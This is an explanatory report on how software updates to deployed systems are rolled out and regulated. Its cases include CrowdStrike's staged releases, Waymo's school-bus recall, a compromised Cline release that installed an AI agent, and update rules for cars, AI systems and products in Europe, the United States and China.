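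CrowdStrike now sends new patterns to a small test group and then to successively larger ones, with a waiting period after each step. "We are now treating the content updates as code," Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, told Congress, as CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec* reports. Customers can also delay updates, though Meyers acknowledged that those who do will lack the latest threat information, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress, shares updates*. A stage of a few hours would have been enough for this kind of update, and 150 days would be far too long.

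Makers of AI agents are also tempted to treat a prompt change or a feature flag as too minor to roll out in stages. The outdated instructions that xAI sent to Grok in July 2025 were a change of this kind, not a new model.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for such a bus and then drove on while children were getting on or off. Waymo owns the cars, so it had no private owners to tell or ask.

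Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. The cars had long had functions that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and set off to clear the path. Waymo told NHTSA that this behaviour "only manifested with" the August release, which it had deployed broadly by mid-September. The first known case was on 22 September.

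Waymo has the logs and had little to gain from blaming its own release, so its explanation is probably right for the fault it describes, but it may not cover every incident. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars* reported that the Austin school district had videos of 20 illegal passes since the first week of classes in August, which was before the broad deployment. Waymo also says its engineers found the fault while analysing "increased rates" of cars passing buses, which suggests that a few had done so before. The release seems to have made an occasional problem considerably worse.

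In its 3 December letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for the evidence that could settle this question: the software version in each incident and every relevant change since March 2020.

The gap between the release date and mid-September suggests that Waymo did not update every car at once, but the limited release did not expose the fault. The formula helps explain why. Waymo knew of 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November. Over those 51 days its 3,067 cars could have provided at most about 156,000 car-days, which makes at least one citation per 13,000 car-days. At that rate, a four-week trial on 300 cars (an invented figure, since Waymo has not published the real one) would have had a little under a half chance of producing even one citation. Waymo's own monitoring should do better than relying on police citations, and it did catch the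 first known case, but it works only if somebody is looking for the right thing. The fault was harder to catch than CrowdStrike's, which would have shown up on nearly any computer within minutes, because it needed a stopped bus and a particular wrong prediction.

Staging also slowed the repair. Waymo decided on 30 October to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule, but installed it gradually between 5 and 17 November, and the citations continued until the 14th. The gradual rollout was reasonable, since a rushed fix can introduce a new fault, but cars without the fix were still encountering school buses in the meantime. According to School Bus Fleet, Austin's school district complained that five violations came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo had assured it that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars that did not have the fix yet.

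In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's fix was adequate, because most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo finished installing it (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The inquiry covers 2,895 cars, and NHTSA has not yet found that the fix failed. Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, and NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, according to a blog post by Bot Mutiny (*NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026).

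At least one later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and asked a remote worker whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US agency that investigates transport accidents. No software fix for the August fault would have prevented this. A rollout that tests only the software can miss mistakes by the people who assist the fleet.

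The August release put the same fault into every Waymo car that received it, in every city. Five human drivers also passed the same bus that morning, but their bad decisions aren't evidence of how drivers in Atlanta behave. Waymo's fleet may well be safer than human drivers overall. Its chief safety officer said in December 2025 that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo also reported no collisions from the school-bus fault.

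### Hijacked updates

A staged rollout protects people from a maker's mistakes much better than from an attacker who has taken over the maker's updates. Devices install any update that arrives with valid credentials, so someone who steals those credentials can reach every device the maker can. The attacker may be able to skip the stages, or send an update that behaves normally until the rollout is complete.

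On 17 February 2026 an attacker used this route to install an AI agent through Cline, a coding assistant that many developers run from the command line. The attacker released a tampered version, 2.3.0, using a publishing credential that Cline should already have cancelled. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) reports that the only change from the previous version was an added instruction to install OpenClaw, an open-source autonomous agent, on the developer's machine. Developers downloaded the release roughly 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline replaced it. A security advisory published two days later, GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), gives the same account.

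Nobody told the developers about OpenClaw or gave them a chance to refuse it, and Cline didn't know about it either. The damage was small. OpenClaw is legitimate software, Cline found that nobody had taken users' data, and Cline's extensions for popular code editors were unaffected. But the attacker could have installed something more harmful, and a coding assistant often runs on a machine with passwords and access to a company's code.

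A security researcher reported the underlying weakness to Cline on 1 January, but the company did nothing until he published it on 9 February. It then tried to cancel the exposed credentials but deleted the wrong one. Each new release now includes a cryptographic record of the source code and the automated process that produced it, and Cline no longer keeps long-lived credentials for publishing the command-line tool. Developers who waited a day before updating never received OpenClaw, but the same delay would have left them exposed if the update had been an urgent security fix.

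## What must carmakers do before sending new driving functions to cars already sold?

Code signing and staged rollouts are mostly voluntary, but carmakers also have legal duties, which differ widely between markets. To compare these duties, suppose a carmaker sold cars last year that steer themselves on motorways while the driver's hands are on the wheel. Each car has a camera that tracks the driver's eyes. The carmaker now wants to send an update that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways as long as they keep watching the road, which is still level 2 driver assistance.

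In Europe, an approval authority has to accept a new driving function before customers' cars receive it. In the United States, the carmaker can send it without waiting for government approval. In China, the carmaker most likely needs a government permit, and each owner has to confirm the installation.

### Europe: an audited company and an approved car

Europe and Japan, among others, use type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle model before anyone may sell it. The approval describes the car as tested, so a later update can make that description wrong. UN Regulation 156, which entered into force on 22 January 2021 (*UN Regulation No 156*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2021), is meant to keep the approval and the car consistent. One reason for the regulation was that carmakers wanted to add functions. *UN Regulation 156 Software Update & Software Updates Management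 System* (Zastrow, 2021), a presentation by a technical chairman of the carmakers' association OICA, mentions plans to add driver assistance to cars that already have owners.

According to the regulation's text in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, a carmaker first needs a certificate for its software update management system, meaning its procedures for planning, checking and recording updates. The certificate lasts up to three years, and the approval authority can inspect the company at any time and withdraw the certificate. The VCA, Britain's approval authority, explains in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that it assesses the management system and interviews the people involved, which is a very different approach from conventional vehicle regulations. It also tests a car to check that the company has done what its documents describe.

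Clause 7.1.1.9, which matters most for new functions, requires carmakers to have a process to assess and record whether new software would "add, alter or enable any functions that were not present, or enabled" when the car was approved. The carmaker has to consider whether the approval file needs changing, whether the old test results no longer cover the car, and whether the change affects the approval. All three are probably true for hands-free steering.

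Because the clause uses the word "enable", it would still apply if a carmaker built the hands-free code into the car at the factory and switched it on a year later. The regulation also counts a change of configuration parameters as part of an update, so CrowdStrike's old distinction between configuration data and code would not help a carmaker.

But the clause requires only an assessment. A carmaker could assess a new radio function, record it, and send it out without the authority reviewing or approving it. If the change affects something the approval covers, such as steering, the carmaker has to go back to the authority. The authority can then accept that the existing approval still holds or demand a new test report. If the changed system passes, the authority extends the approval and the update can go out.

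The carmaker makes the first judgement about which updates need to go to the authority. The audit is important because an authority that sees only the updates a company chooses to submit has to trust that judgement.

Some cars sold last year may fall outside Regulation 156. According to the VCA, the EU applied it in July 2022 to new models whose makers send updates that affect approved characteristics, in July 2024 to all new models, and only in July 2026 to newly built cars of older models. The steering in a car outside the regulation would still need approval, but the company might not have an audited system for updating it. In 2021, Zastrow listed national registration laws among the things that countries still had to harmonise before cars on the road could receive changes that affect their approval.

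### A number for the approved software

An inspector cannot tell by looking at a car whether it has the approved steering software. Regulation 156 therefore provides for an RX software identification number, or RXSWIN, where X stands for the regulation that covers the system.

Zastrow gives an example using Regulation 79, which covers steering. A car's approved software has the number R79SWIN 0023. The carmaker develops a new version that affects compliance with Regulation 79, and the authority extends the approval. The carmaker gives the new version the number 0024 and informs the authorities that cars already on the road may have it. At the next periodic inspection, an inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port and check that the software is authorised.

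The original regulation let carmakers omit the number if they declared their software versions to the authority. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2024), an entry on a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists an April 2024 proposal that would have made the number mandatory and let countries stop registering new cars without one by 2028. The UN forum that writes vehicle regulations later sent a revision of the number rules, the 01 series of amendments, to a vote in November 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025).

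Regulators and carmakers then spent much of 2026 working out what the revision meant. The hands-free update might affect steering, emergency braking and lane keeping, each of which is approved under a separate regulation. Under the interpretation in a paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, the 01 series requires a number for every approval that the carmaker assesses during the update, unless it plans no updates to that system. The paper also proposes dropping the duty to declare every version change.

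In February 2026 the representative of OICA, the carmakers' association, doubted the value of writing the number into each regulation and warned of circular references, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026). France's representative replied that the UN forum had asked for the work but set no deadline. By September there was a proposal to amend 13 regulations together, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026), and the working party asked for a revised text for its next session. The proposal also makes clear that a carmaker can keep extending an approval for updates after it stops building the model, which would help owners of older cars.

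I can see why carmakers resist doing this dull work 13 times, but an inspector who finds no number has to rely on the carmaker to say whether the software is the approved version.

### What owners must be able to learn

Before an update installs, Regulation 156 requires that the car's user can find out its purpose, any changes to the car's functions, how long installation will take, which functions will be unavailable during installation, and how to install the update safely. Afterwards, the user must be able to learn whether the update worked and what changed.

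That is a good list for a notice, but the regulation is less demanding about who reads it. The user only has to be "able to be informed", so release notes that hardly anyone opens would seem to be enough. The definition of "vehicle user" is also broad, covering owners, drivers, fleet managers' staff, authorised technicians and the carmaker's own employees. Read literally, it would let a carmaker comply by informing only its own employees. An authority would be unlikely to accept that, but the drafters do seem to have had in mind whoever installs the update, who is not always the person whose car is changing.

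Regulation 156 does not require carmakers to get owners' consent for an update, though the imaginary carmaker would have to make information about hands-free steering available to them. If an update fails, the car must be able to return to its earlier software or to a safe state, but the regulation gives owners no right to reverse a successful update they dislike.

### Regulation 171 and Tesla's European approval

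Regulation 156 covers the update process, and UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance itself, including how a system makes sure that the driver is paying attention. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gives two examples of approvals for hands-off driving on motorways. BMW's includes automated lane changes. Ford got its approval through Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval rules, which lets a member state make an exception for technology the common rules do not yet cover, as heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* explains. The imaginary carmaker could probably follow BMW and would need Article 39 only for functions that Regulation 171 does not allow.

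Tesla needed both for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers in towns as well as on motorways. Tesla submitted documents on more than 400 requirements, according to Electrek (2026). RDW approved the system for Dutch roads on 10 April 2026 after assessing it for more than 18 months.

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs by RDW, over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, and data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe. RDW compared test cars using the system with recent Teslas that did not have it, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics. RDW also notes that European and American Teslas run different software, so results from one region don't carry over directly to the other.

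This is a serious examination, but a test of this size cannot establish how often a car will crash. By the rule of three, even 1.8 million kilometres without a serious collision would only rule out a rate above one per 600,000 kilometres. Tesla's figure for the average American driver is lower and works out at one per 1.1 million kilometres. Tests can expose a poor design, such as a camera that fails to detect a driver reading a newspaper, but they are much less likely to reveal a rare fault at one junction.

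For that reason, RDW has kept monitoring the system, at least by requiring Tesla to report every month instead of every year. In June, RDW said that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands since the approval without any "relevant incidents". If that includes all serious collisions, and the system was driving the whole way, the same rule gives an upper limit of one serious collision per 8 million kilometres. RDW has also become more careful in its claims. It called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" when it issued the approval, but "at least as safe" in June.

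The approved version let drivers set it to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, which other governments disliked. Germany objected to this and to the name "Full Self-Driving", which its transport ministry called misleading because drivers have to pay attention throughout. In talks in September, Tesla offered a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, and the two sides agreed on a margin of 10% (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). The ministry reasoned that going slightly over the limit can sometimes help traffic flow (Nedelea, *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*).

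Tesla changed the name on its German website in October. Lambert found that the new page still advertised the car as able to drive "almost anywhere" under supervision and as seven times safer than human drivers. Drivers who rely on the rest of the page may not be much better informed than before.

*Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reported that the software change needed RDW's agreement, which RDW announced on 3 November. The margin also returns to zero each time the car starts, according to *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. RDW found that the update would not harm how the system works and that the existing approval still covered it. It notified nine other countries that rely on that approval.

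An authority can therefore check an update in advance without starting the whole approval again. But the RXSWIN has to change only when an update leads to an extended or new approval, so in this case an inspector could not rely on it to tell cars with the 10% limit from cars that could still go 50% over.

The Dutch approval remains provisional. EU countries are due to vote on it on 15 December 2026, and it needs the support of 15 of the 27, representing at least 65% of the population. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that France will vote in favour, and that a rejection would invalidate the approvals already granted by the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries. Tesla would then presumably have to switch off a function for which European subscribers pay €99 a month. The committee had met twice without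 voting, according to The News International's *EU delays key talks to approving Tesla’s self-driving tech* (2026). Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026) reports that the European Commission has confirmed it wants further safety changes before approval.

Road-safety campaigners thought this procedure too weak. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), ETSC objected in April that an unelected committee, meeting behind closed doors, could allow hands-off driving in every European city on the basis of one country's decision. The concern about secrecy still stands. Reliance on one country's decision has proved less serious than ETSC expected, because other countries did not simply accept RDW's judgement. Finland's transport agency was still assessing the system for Finnish conditions in June (Traficom, 2026) and recognised the Dutch approval only in November,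 according to *Finland approves Tesla driver assistance system* (Vimal, 2026). Tesla also cut the speed margin because it needed votes.

### The United States: release first

American carmakers certify for themselves that each new car meets the federal safety standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards. No federal standard covers how driver assistance should steer, so the imaginary carmaker could send out hands-free motorway driving without asking NHTSA, much as Rivian extended its hands-free system in December 2025.

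The carmaker must still meet existing standards. In 2022 Tesla recalled about 579,000 cars over Boombox, a function added by update that played sounds through an outside speaker. The sounds could drown out the warning noise that electric cars must make for pedestrians. Type approval might have caught this conflict before release, but in the United States the function had been available for more than a year before the recall.

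In US law, a carmaker that determines its cars have a safety defect or break a federal standard must carry out a recall. It must report the problem to NHTSA within five working days, notify owners, and fix it free of charge. These duties are the same whether the fix is an over-the-air update or a new brake part.

An update counts as a recall remedy because of the problem it corrects. Adding hands-free steering is not a recall. But if drivers then fell asleep because the car's camera did not monitor them properly, an update to fix the monitoring probably would be.

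Carmakers have an incentive to present a safety fix as an ordinary improvement, since this avoids the paperwork and publicity of a recall. In September 2021, Tesla sent out an update that helped Autopilot recognise the flashing lights of emergency vehicles, but it did not file a recall notice. The next month, NHTSA asked Tesla why, and told it that a carmaker must file a notice when it uses an over-the-air update to reduce an unreasonable safety risk. Without a notice, owners might never learn that their cars had been dangerous, and researchers would have no public record of the defect.

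### The Autopilot recall of December 2023

NHTSA opened an investigation into Autopilot in August 2021, after several Teslas using it struck vehicles at emergency scenes. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all the Teslas on American roads. According to the recall report, Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis but agreed to send an update. The update made the warnings more prominent, added checks on drivers who used Autosteer away from motorways, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

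NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse seemed to play a part. It immediately opened a new one into the remedy, because updated cars were still crashing and NHTSA's first tests of them had raised concerns. In a letter to Tesla in May, the agency counted 20 crashes of cars that had received the update.

Without mileage figures, twenty crashes don't show whether the remedy worked. NHTSA also found that part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and that a driver could readily reverse it.

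Letting owners refuse an update offers protection when the update adds a capability, but it can defeat the purpose of one that adds a safeguard. The drivers most likely to switch off attention monitoring are the ones who need it, and the people they might hit have no say in that choice.

NHTSA also asked why Tesla had released other updates that appeared to address the same concerns without including them in the recall. A regulator that acts only after release has to work out which of a company's many updates were really repairs, and European authorities face the same sorting problem before release.

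### China: permits and the owner's confirmation

China checks some updates before release and requires the owner's agreement to all of them. A joint notice from its industry ministry and its market regulator, issued on 25 February 2025, distinguishes four kinds of update, according to the law firm CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*:

1. If an update leaves the car's main technical parameters unchanged, the carmaker files a record with the authorities and can go ahead.
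2. If it changes those parameters, the carmaker needs a permit for the changed product as well.
3. If it involves autonomous driving functions, the carmaker needs a permit under the rules for bringing vehicles to market.
4. If it repairs a defect, the recall rules apply, and the carmaker must stop producing and selling the defective cars.

The same notice expanded the main technical parameters to include details of driver assistance and of how the car interacts with its driver, so hands-free steering would most likely be in the second group.

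The carmaker must then tell users the purpose of the update, what it changes, how long it will take and which functions they will lose in the meantime. This list is nearly the same as the one in Regulation 156, but the carmaker must also get the user's confirmation before installing anything. CMS does not mention a right to accept only part of an update, so an owner who wants a security fix but not hands-free steering may have to take both or neither.

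Afterwards, carmakers must also report within 48 hours any accident that occurs while driver assistance is in use, or within 24 hours if somebody is hurt or killed. Every quarter they must report how many cars have the system, and how many hours and kilometres it has driven. Two US senators complained that NHTSA does not require these quarterly figures.

The notice sets no penalties of its own. Other rules allow fines of 10,000 to 1 million yuan, which is little money for a large carmaker, but in severe cases the authorities can revoke a licence.

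In August 2025, China's market regulator published draft rules that would ban carmakers from sending updates without filing them first, sending customers software that hasn't been thoroughly tested, and using updates to hide defects. Cui Dongshu of the China Passenger Car Association said the aim was to stop companies from sending customers underdeveloped driver assistance (Ge, 2025, *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control*). In the United States, Tesla developed FSD by having customers try unfinished versions on public roads, a practice that would be hard to reconcile with the ban on software that hasn't been thoroughly tested.

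Two mandatory national standards add technical requirements. GB 44496-2024, on software updates, has applied to new models since 1 January 2026. It broadly follows Regulation 156, requiring an update management system and vehicle tests. The other standard, on driver assistance, applies from 1 January 2027. It sets requirements for functions, data recording and user training, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). The imaginary carmaker would have to take account of this standard too if it waited until January 2027.

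Carmakers in China released 2,003 feature updates in January 2026 and 1,229 in February, and the total for 2025 was 36.7% higher than the year before, according to ChinaEVHome's *China Auto OTA Updates Hit 1,229 in Feb as Pace Moderates* (2026). Six start-ups accounted for 243 of the February updates, so the figures probably count individual functions, several of which can arrive in one download. Even so, January's total comes to about 65 a day, too many for officials to examine each one closely. A simple filing for minor changes leaves them more time for updates that affect driving.

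### Who decides, and when

| Hands-free update | Europe | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The approval authority | The carmaker | The industry ministry, by permit |
| Before or after release? | Before, with reports afterwards | After, through investigations and recalls | Before, with reports afterwards |
| Must the owner be told? | The information must be available | Only if it is a recall | Yes |
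| Must the owner be asked? | No | No | Yes |
| Can the owner refuse? | Up to the carmaker | Up to the carmaker | Yes, by not confirming |

China's written rules are the strictest in protecting both the public and the owner, but they may not work well in practice, because a confirmation button does little for an owner who presses it without reading. European owners can often choose whether to get new driving functions, although Regulation 156 does not guarantee them that choice. For example, Tesla sells its system in Europe as a paid extra.

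For people outside the car, the timing of the review matters more than the button. A Dutch authority examined Tesla's system for 18 months before customers could use it. In the United States, Teslas rolled through stop signs for over a year before NHTSA and the company agreed on a recall. Advance approval doesn't guarantee good judgement, as the 50% speed margin showed, but it lets someone other than the carmaker object before any customer's car changes.

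### Does approval delay safety fixes?

Carmakers rightly object that prior approval also delays repairs. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 car-days. In a fleet of 2 million cars, it occurs 20 times a day. If an authority takes four weeks to approve the fix, the fault occurs another 560 times. By contrast, drivers who wait four weeks for hands-free steering only lose some convenience.

There is little evidence that this has happened on any scale. OICA's recorded complaint in February 2026 was about duplicated rules, not about a repair that came too late. Tesla's reduced speed margin in Europe is one dated example of a change that made a system more cautious. Tesla and Germany discussed it in September, and RDW announced its agreement on 3 November, five to nine weeks later. Tesla needed some of that time to write and test the software, and the dates do not show how long RDW took.

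Fixes can also be slow when no approval is required. Waymo needed no authority's permission to correct its school-bus software, but almost three weeks passed between its decision to release the fix early and the last installation. The Autopilot recall came 28 months after NHTSA opened its investigation. Most of that time went into establishing that there was a defect and deciding what to do about it. In Europe, an authority would have done part of that work before the feature's release.

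In Europe, many fixes would not have to wait, because a carmaker can repair a bug in the navigation screen or close a security hole without extending an approval if the change does not affect the approved characteristics. The objection is strongest for braking and steering, where a repair may alter what the authority tested and where delay is most dangerous.

China's notice suggests a way to reduce the conflict. When a recall repair changes the main technical parameters, the carmaker needs a new permit before it can resume production. As CMS describes it, this condition applies only to building more cars, so repairs to cars already on the road don't have to wait for the permit. European authorities could let urgent repairs go out at once and examine them afterwards. Carmakers would then have to send those repairs separately from new functions. Otherwise, they could package hands-free steering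 with a brake fix and deliver it before authorities had examined it.

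## When do product-safety laws treat an updated device as a new product?

Most products reach European buyers without the advance approval that cars need. The maker of a vacuum cleaner or a smart speaker usually assesses the product itself, signs a declaration that it meets the rules and attaches the CE mark. Only some riskier products need an outside assessor. An update can change a product so much that the old assessment no longer covers it. EU law calls this a substantial modification and treats the product as new, so whoever made the change has to assess it again.

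The Blue Guide, the European Commission's 2022 handbook on product rules, sets out a general test for whether a modified product counts as new. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels research centre CERRE, summarises the three criteria the product must meet: its performance, purpose or type has changed in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee; the hazard is different or the risk is higher; and somebody supplies the product or puts it into service. Software updates can count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance.

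Even when an updated device counts as a new product, the maker doesn't have to repeat tests on anything the update didn't change. If the maker was allowed to assess the original product itself, it can usually assess the updated one too. No authority has to review the update before its release.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies the test to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants and some AI built into regulated products. Under Article 3(23), a change made after sale is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and if it does one of two things:

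- it affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which cover matters such as accuracy and human oversight
- it changes the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. However, when a system keeps learning after sale, the resulting changes are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them.

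CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer also uses it to choose staff for promotion and adds a function that judges video recordings, it has probably modified the tool substantially. The retailer then takes on the tool provider's duties.

Replacing the AI model inside the tool with a newer one is harder to classify, because the answer depends on whether the vendor's first assessment allowed for such a swap. The same update could be routine for one vendor and create a new product for another.

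The test mostly does not apply to general-purpose assistants. If a chatbot that nobody sells for a high-risk use gains the ability to operate other programs, there is no initial conformity assessment to compare it with. CERRE points out that such an assistant could begin doing high-risk work through its own actions, without anyone having decided to use it for that, and that the Act's rules on changed purposes do not fit this case well. The paper's series had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in a narrow reading, but a narrow reading would widen the legal gap the paper describes here.

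The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

If a provider has sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly. This gives providers a reason to keep their updates small, or at least to describe them as small.

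### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software that users install and connected hardware, including most of the speakers, phones and robots in a home. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027.

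Under Article 3(30) of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a change after sale is a substantial modification if it affects the product's compliance with the Act's essential cybersecurity requirements, or if it changes the intended purpose for which the product was assessed. The definition doesn't mention foreseen changes, but the Act's introductory text and the Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026 do. In both, the test is whether the maker's original risk assessment covered the new risk.

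Even a small update can qualify. The security consultancy SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026) notes that adding an option to stay logged in can matter, because it may expose login tokens that a thief could use. Bundling a new feature with a security update makes no difference, according to the Act's introductory text, reproduced by Springlex (2024).

Adding a major function may not create a new product if the maker planned for it. Suppose a company sells a program that monitors factory machines, with automatic control of the machines built in but switched off. If the original risk assessment covered that control and its safeguards, the company can probably switch it on later without creating a new product. Under UN Regulation 156, by contrast, a carmaker would still have to assess the change.

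Changes on the maker's servers can count too. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the guidance, remote processing is part of the product if the maker is responsible for it and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. A home robot whose maker runs its planning software in a data centre would therefore be covered even if it downloads nothing, but an ordinary chatbot that people reach only through a website would not be covered.

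Products sold before 11 December 2027 are largely exempt from the Act, apart from its reporting duties. A substantial modification after that date triggers the Act's other requirements, but Orrick notes that these apply only to the modified part if the change doesn't affect the security of the rest of the product.

### Security fixes without new functions

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closer than the other laws here to solving the problem of combined updates. Its rules have four parts:

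1. Where applicable, products must install security updates automatically by default, with "a clear and easy-to-use opt-out mechanism", as Springlex quotes the Act.
2. The maker must notify users of available updates and let them postpone installation for a time.
3. The instructions must explain how to turn automatic installation off.
4. Where technically feasible, the maker must provide security updates separately from functionality updates.

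According to the Act's introductory text, the fourth rule exists so that users don't have to install new functions just to get the latest security updates. The text also exempts products whose users would not reasonably expect automatic updates, such as factory equipment, which could stop production if it restarted at the wrong moment.

If makers follow these rules, the owner of a doorbell camera could have every security patch installed overnight and still decline a new search function. But "technically feasible" is open to dispute. A company with one combined version to test will say that separating security fixes from new functions is impractical, and it will sometimes be right, because a fix can depend on a redesign that also adds functions.

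Another provision further weakens the separation by letting a maker stop providing security updates for an older version of a software product once it has released a substantially modified one. Users must be able to move to the latest version for free and without paying for new hardware. SCHUTZWERK adds that ordinary testing and configuration work doesn't count as a cost. An owner who declines a major new version because of what it can do could therefore end up without security patches. The provision makes sense for a company that would otherwise have to maintain several old versions, but it ignores any disadvantages the new functions have for the user.

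The Act's opt-out also covers only automatic security updates, which people would usually be wise to keep. It does not require manufacturers to ask users before adding a function.

### The Machinery Regulation

The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and covers industrial robots, among much else. Its Article 3(16) defines a substantial modification as a physical or digital change after sale that meets all of these conditions:

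- the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it
- it affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk
- the hazard or risk calls for new guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or for additional measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

*The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide by the consultancy Euronorm, explains that whoever makes such a modification legally becomes the manufacturer and must repeat the CE process. Private people who modify their own machine for their own use are exempt.

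Read literally, the third condition depends on the remedy as well as the danger, so it suits a factory press better than an AI system. When an engineer speeds up a press, it may need a new light barrier wired into its emergency stop. An update that makes a robot's movements less predictable could be just as dangerous, but if no guard would help, it would be arguable whether the update meets the condition.

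### The Product Liability Directive

The new Product Liability Directive concerns who pays if a product hurts somebody, whereas the other three laws concern what a company must do before it supplies the product. The Directive treats software as a product and applies, through national laws that implement it, to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

Under the directive, a modification is substantial if the relevant safety rules classify it as substantial. If those rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial when it both changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

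Under the new directive's introductory text, a product that is substantially modified by an update counts as made available at the moment of the change. A robot bought in 2025 could therefore come under the directive because of an update in 2027. The modification also restarts the ten-year period after which claims normally expire.

### Agreeing changes in advance: US medical devices

All of these tests depend to some extent on what the maker foresaw, but none explains in much detail what counts as foreseeing a change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, does. Since December 2022 it has had explicit legal authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The maker can then release the changes in the plan without applying again for each one. Under the FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, the process works like this:

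1. The maker describes the specific changes it intends to make, for example retraining its software to work with images from another brand of scanner. A promise to improve the software would be too vague.
2. For each change, the maker writes a protocol that says what data it will use, how it will retrain the software, what scores the new version must reach in which tests, and how the update will get to users.
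3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes in combination.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device.
5. When a new version is ready, the maker runs the tests it committed to. If the version passes, the maker can release it and must document what it did. If it fails, the plan doesn't cover its release.

The device must keep its intended use. To make a change that is not in the plan, or to use easier tests, the maker generally has to go back to the FDA.

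Caption Health's Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, is an early example of software with a predetermined change control plan. It shows nurses and doctors how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart, even if they are not ultrasound specialists. The FDA singled out the change control plan in its 2021 action plan for AI software. Such a plan could cover retraining the software to guide the probe more accurately. If the software started to diagnose heart disease from the pictures, it would have a new purpose and need its own review.

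This approach requires a good deal of work from the maker before the first sale, but it gives the regulator something definite to approve. Its weakness is that each product can stay within its own approved plan while the products together operate in a way nobody has tested. CERRE illustrates this with an imaginary hospital, where one AI system estimates how risky an operation is and passes its score to others. One of these suggests doses of anaesthetic, and another decides how readily to raise an alarm about a patient on the ward. The maker of the first system recalibrates it under an approved plan, and the scores become more accurate for elderly patients. But the other systems were tested with the old scores, so the alarm system may now perform worse, although nobody has changed it.

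### A vacuuming robot learns to use the stove

Suppose a company sells a home robot in 2029, when all of these laws apply. The robot has wheels, an arm and a camera, and the company assessed it for vacuuming and moving small objects out of its way. A year later, an update lets it turn on the stove and heat a pan of soup, though the original paperwork doesn't mention cooking.

| Law | Is the update a substantial modification? | What the maker has to assess again |
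|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Probably not, because the robot is unlikely to be high-risk | Nothing |
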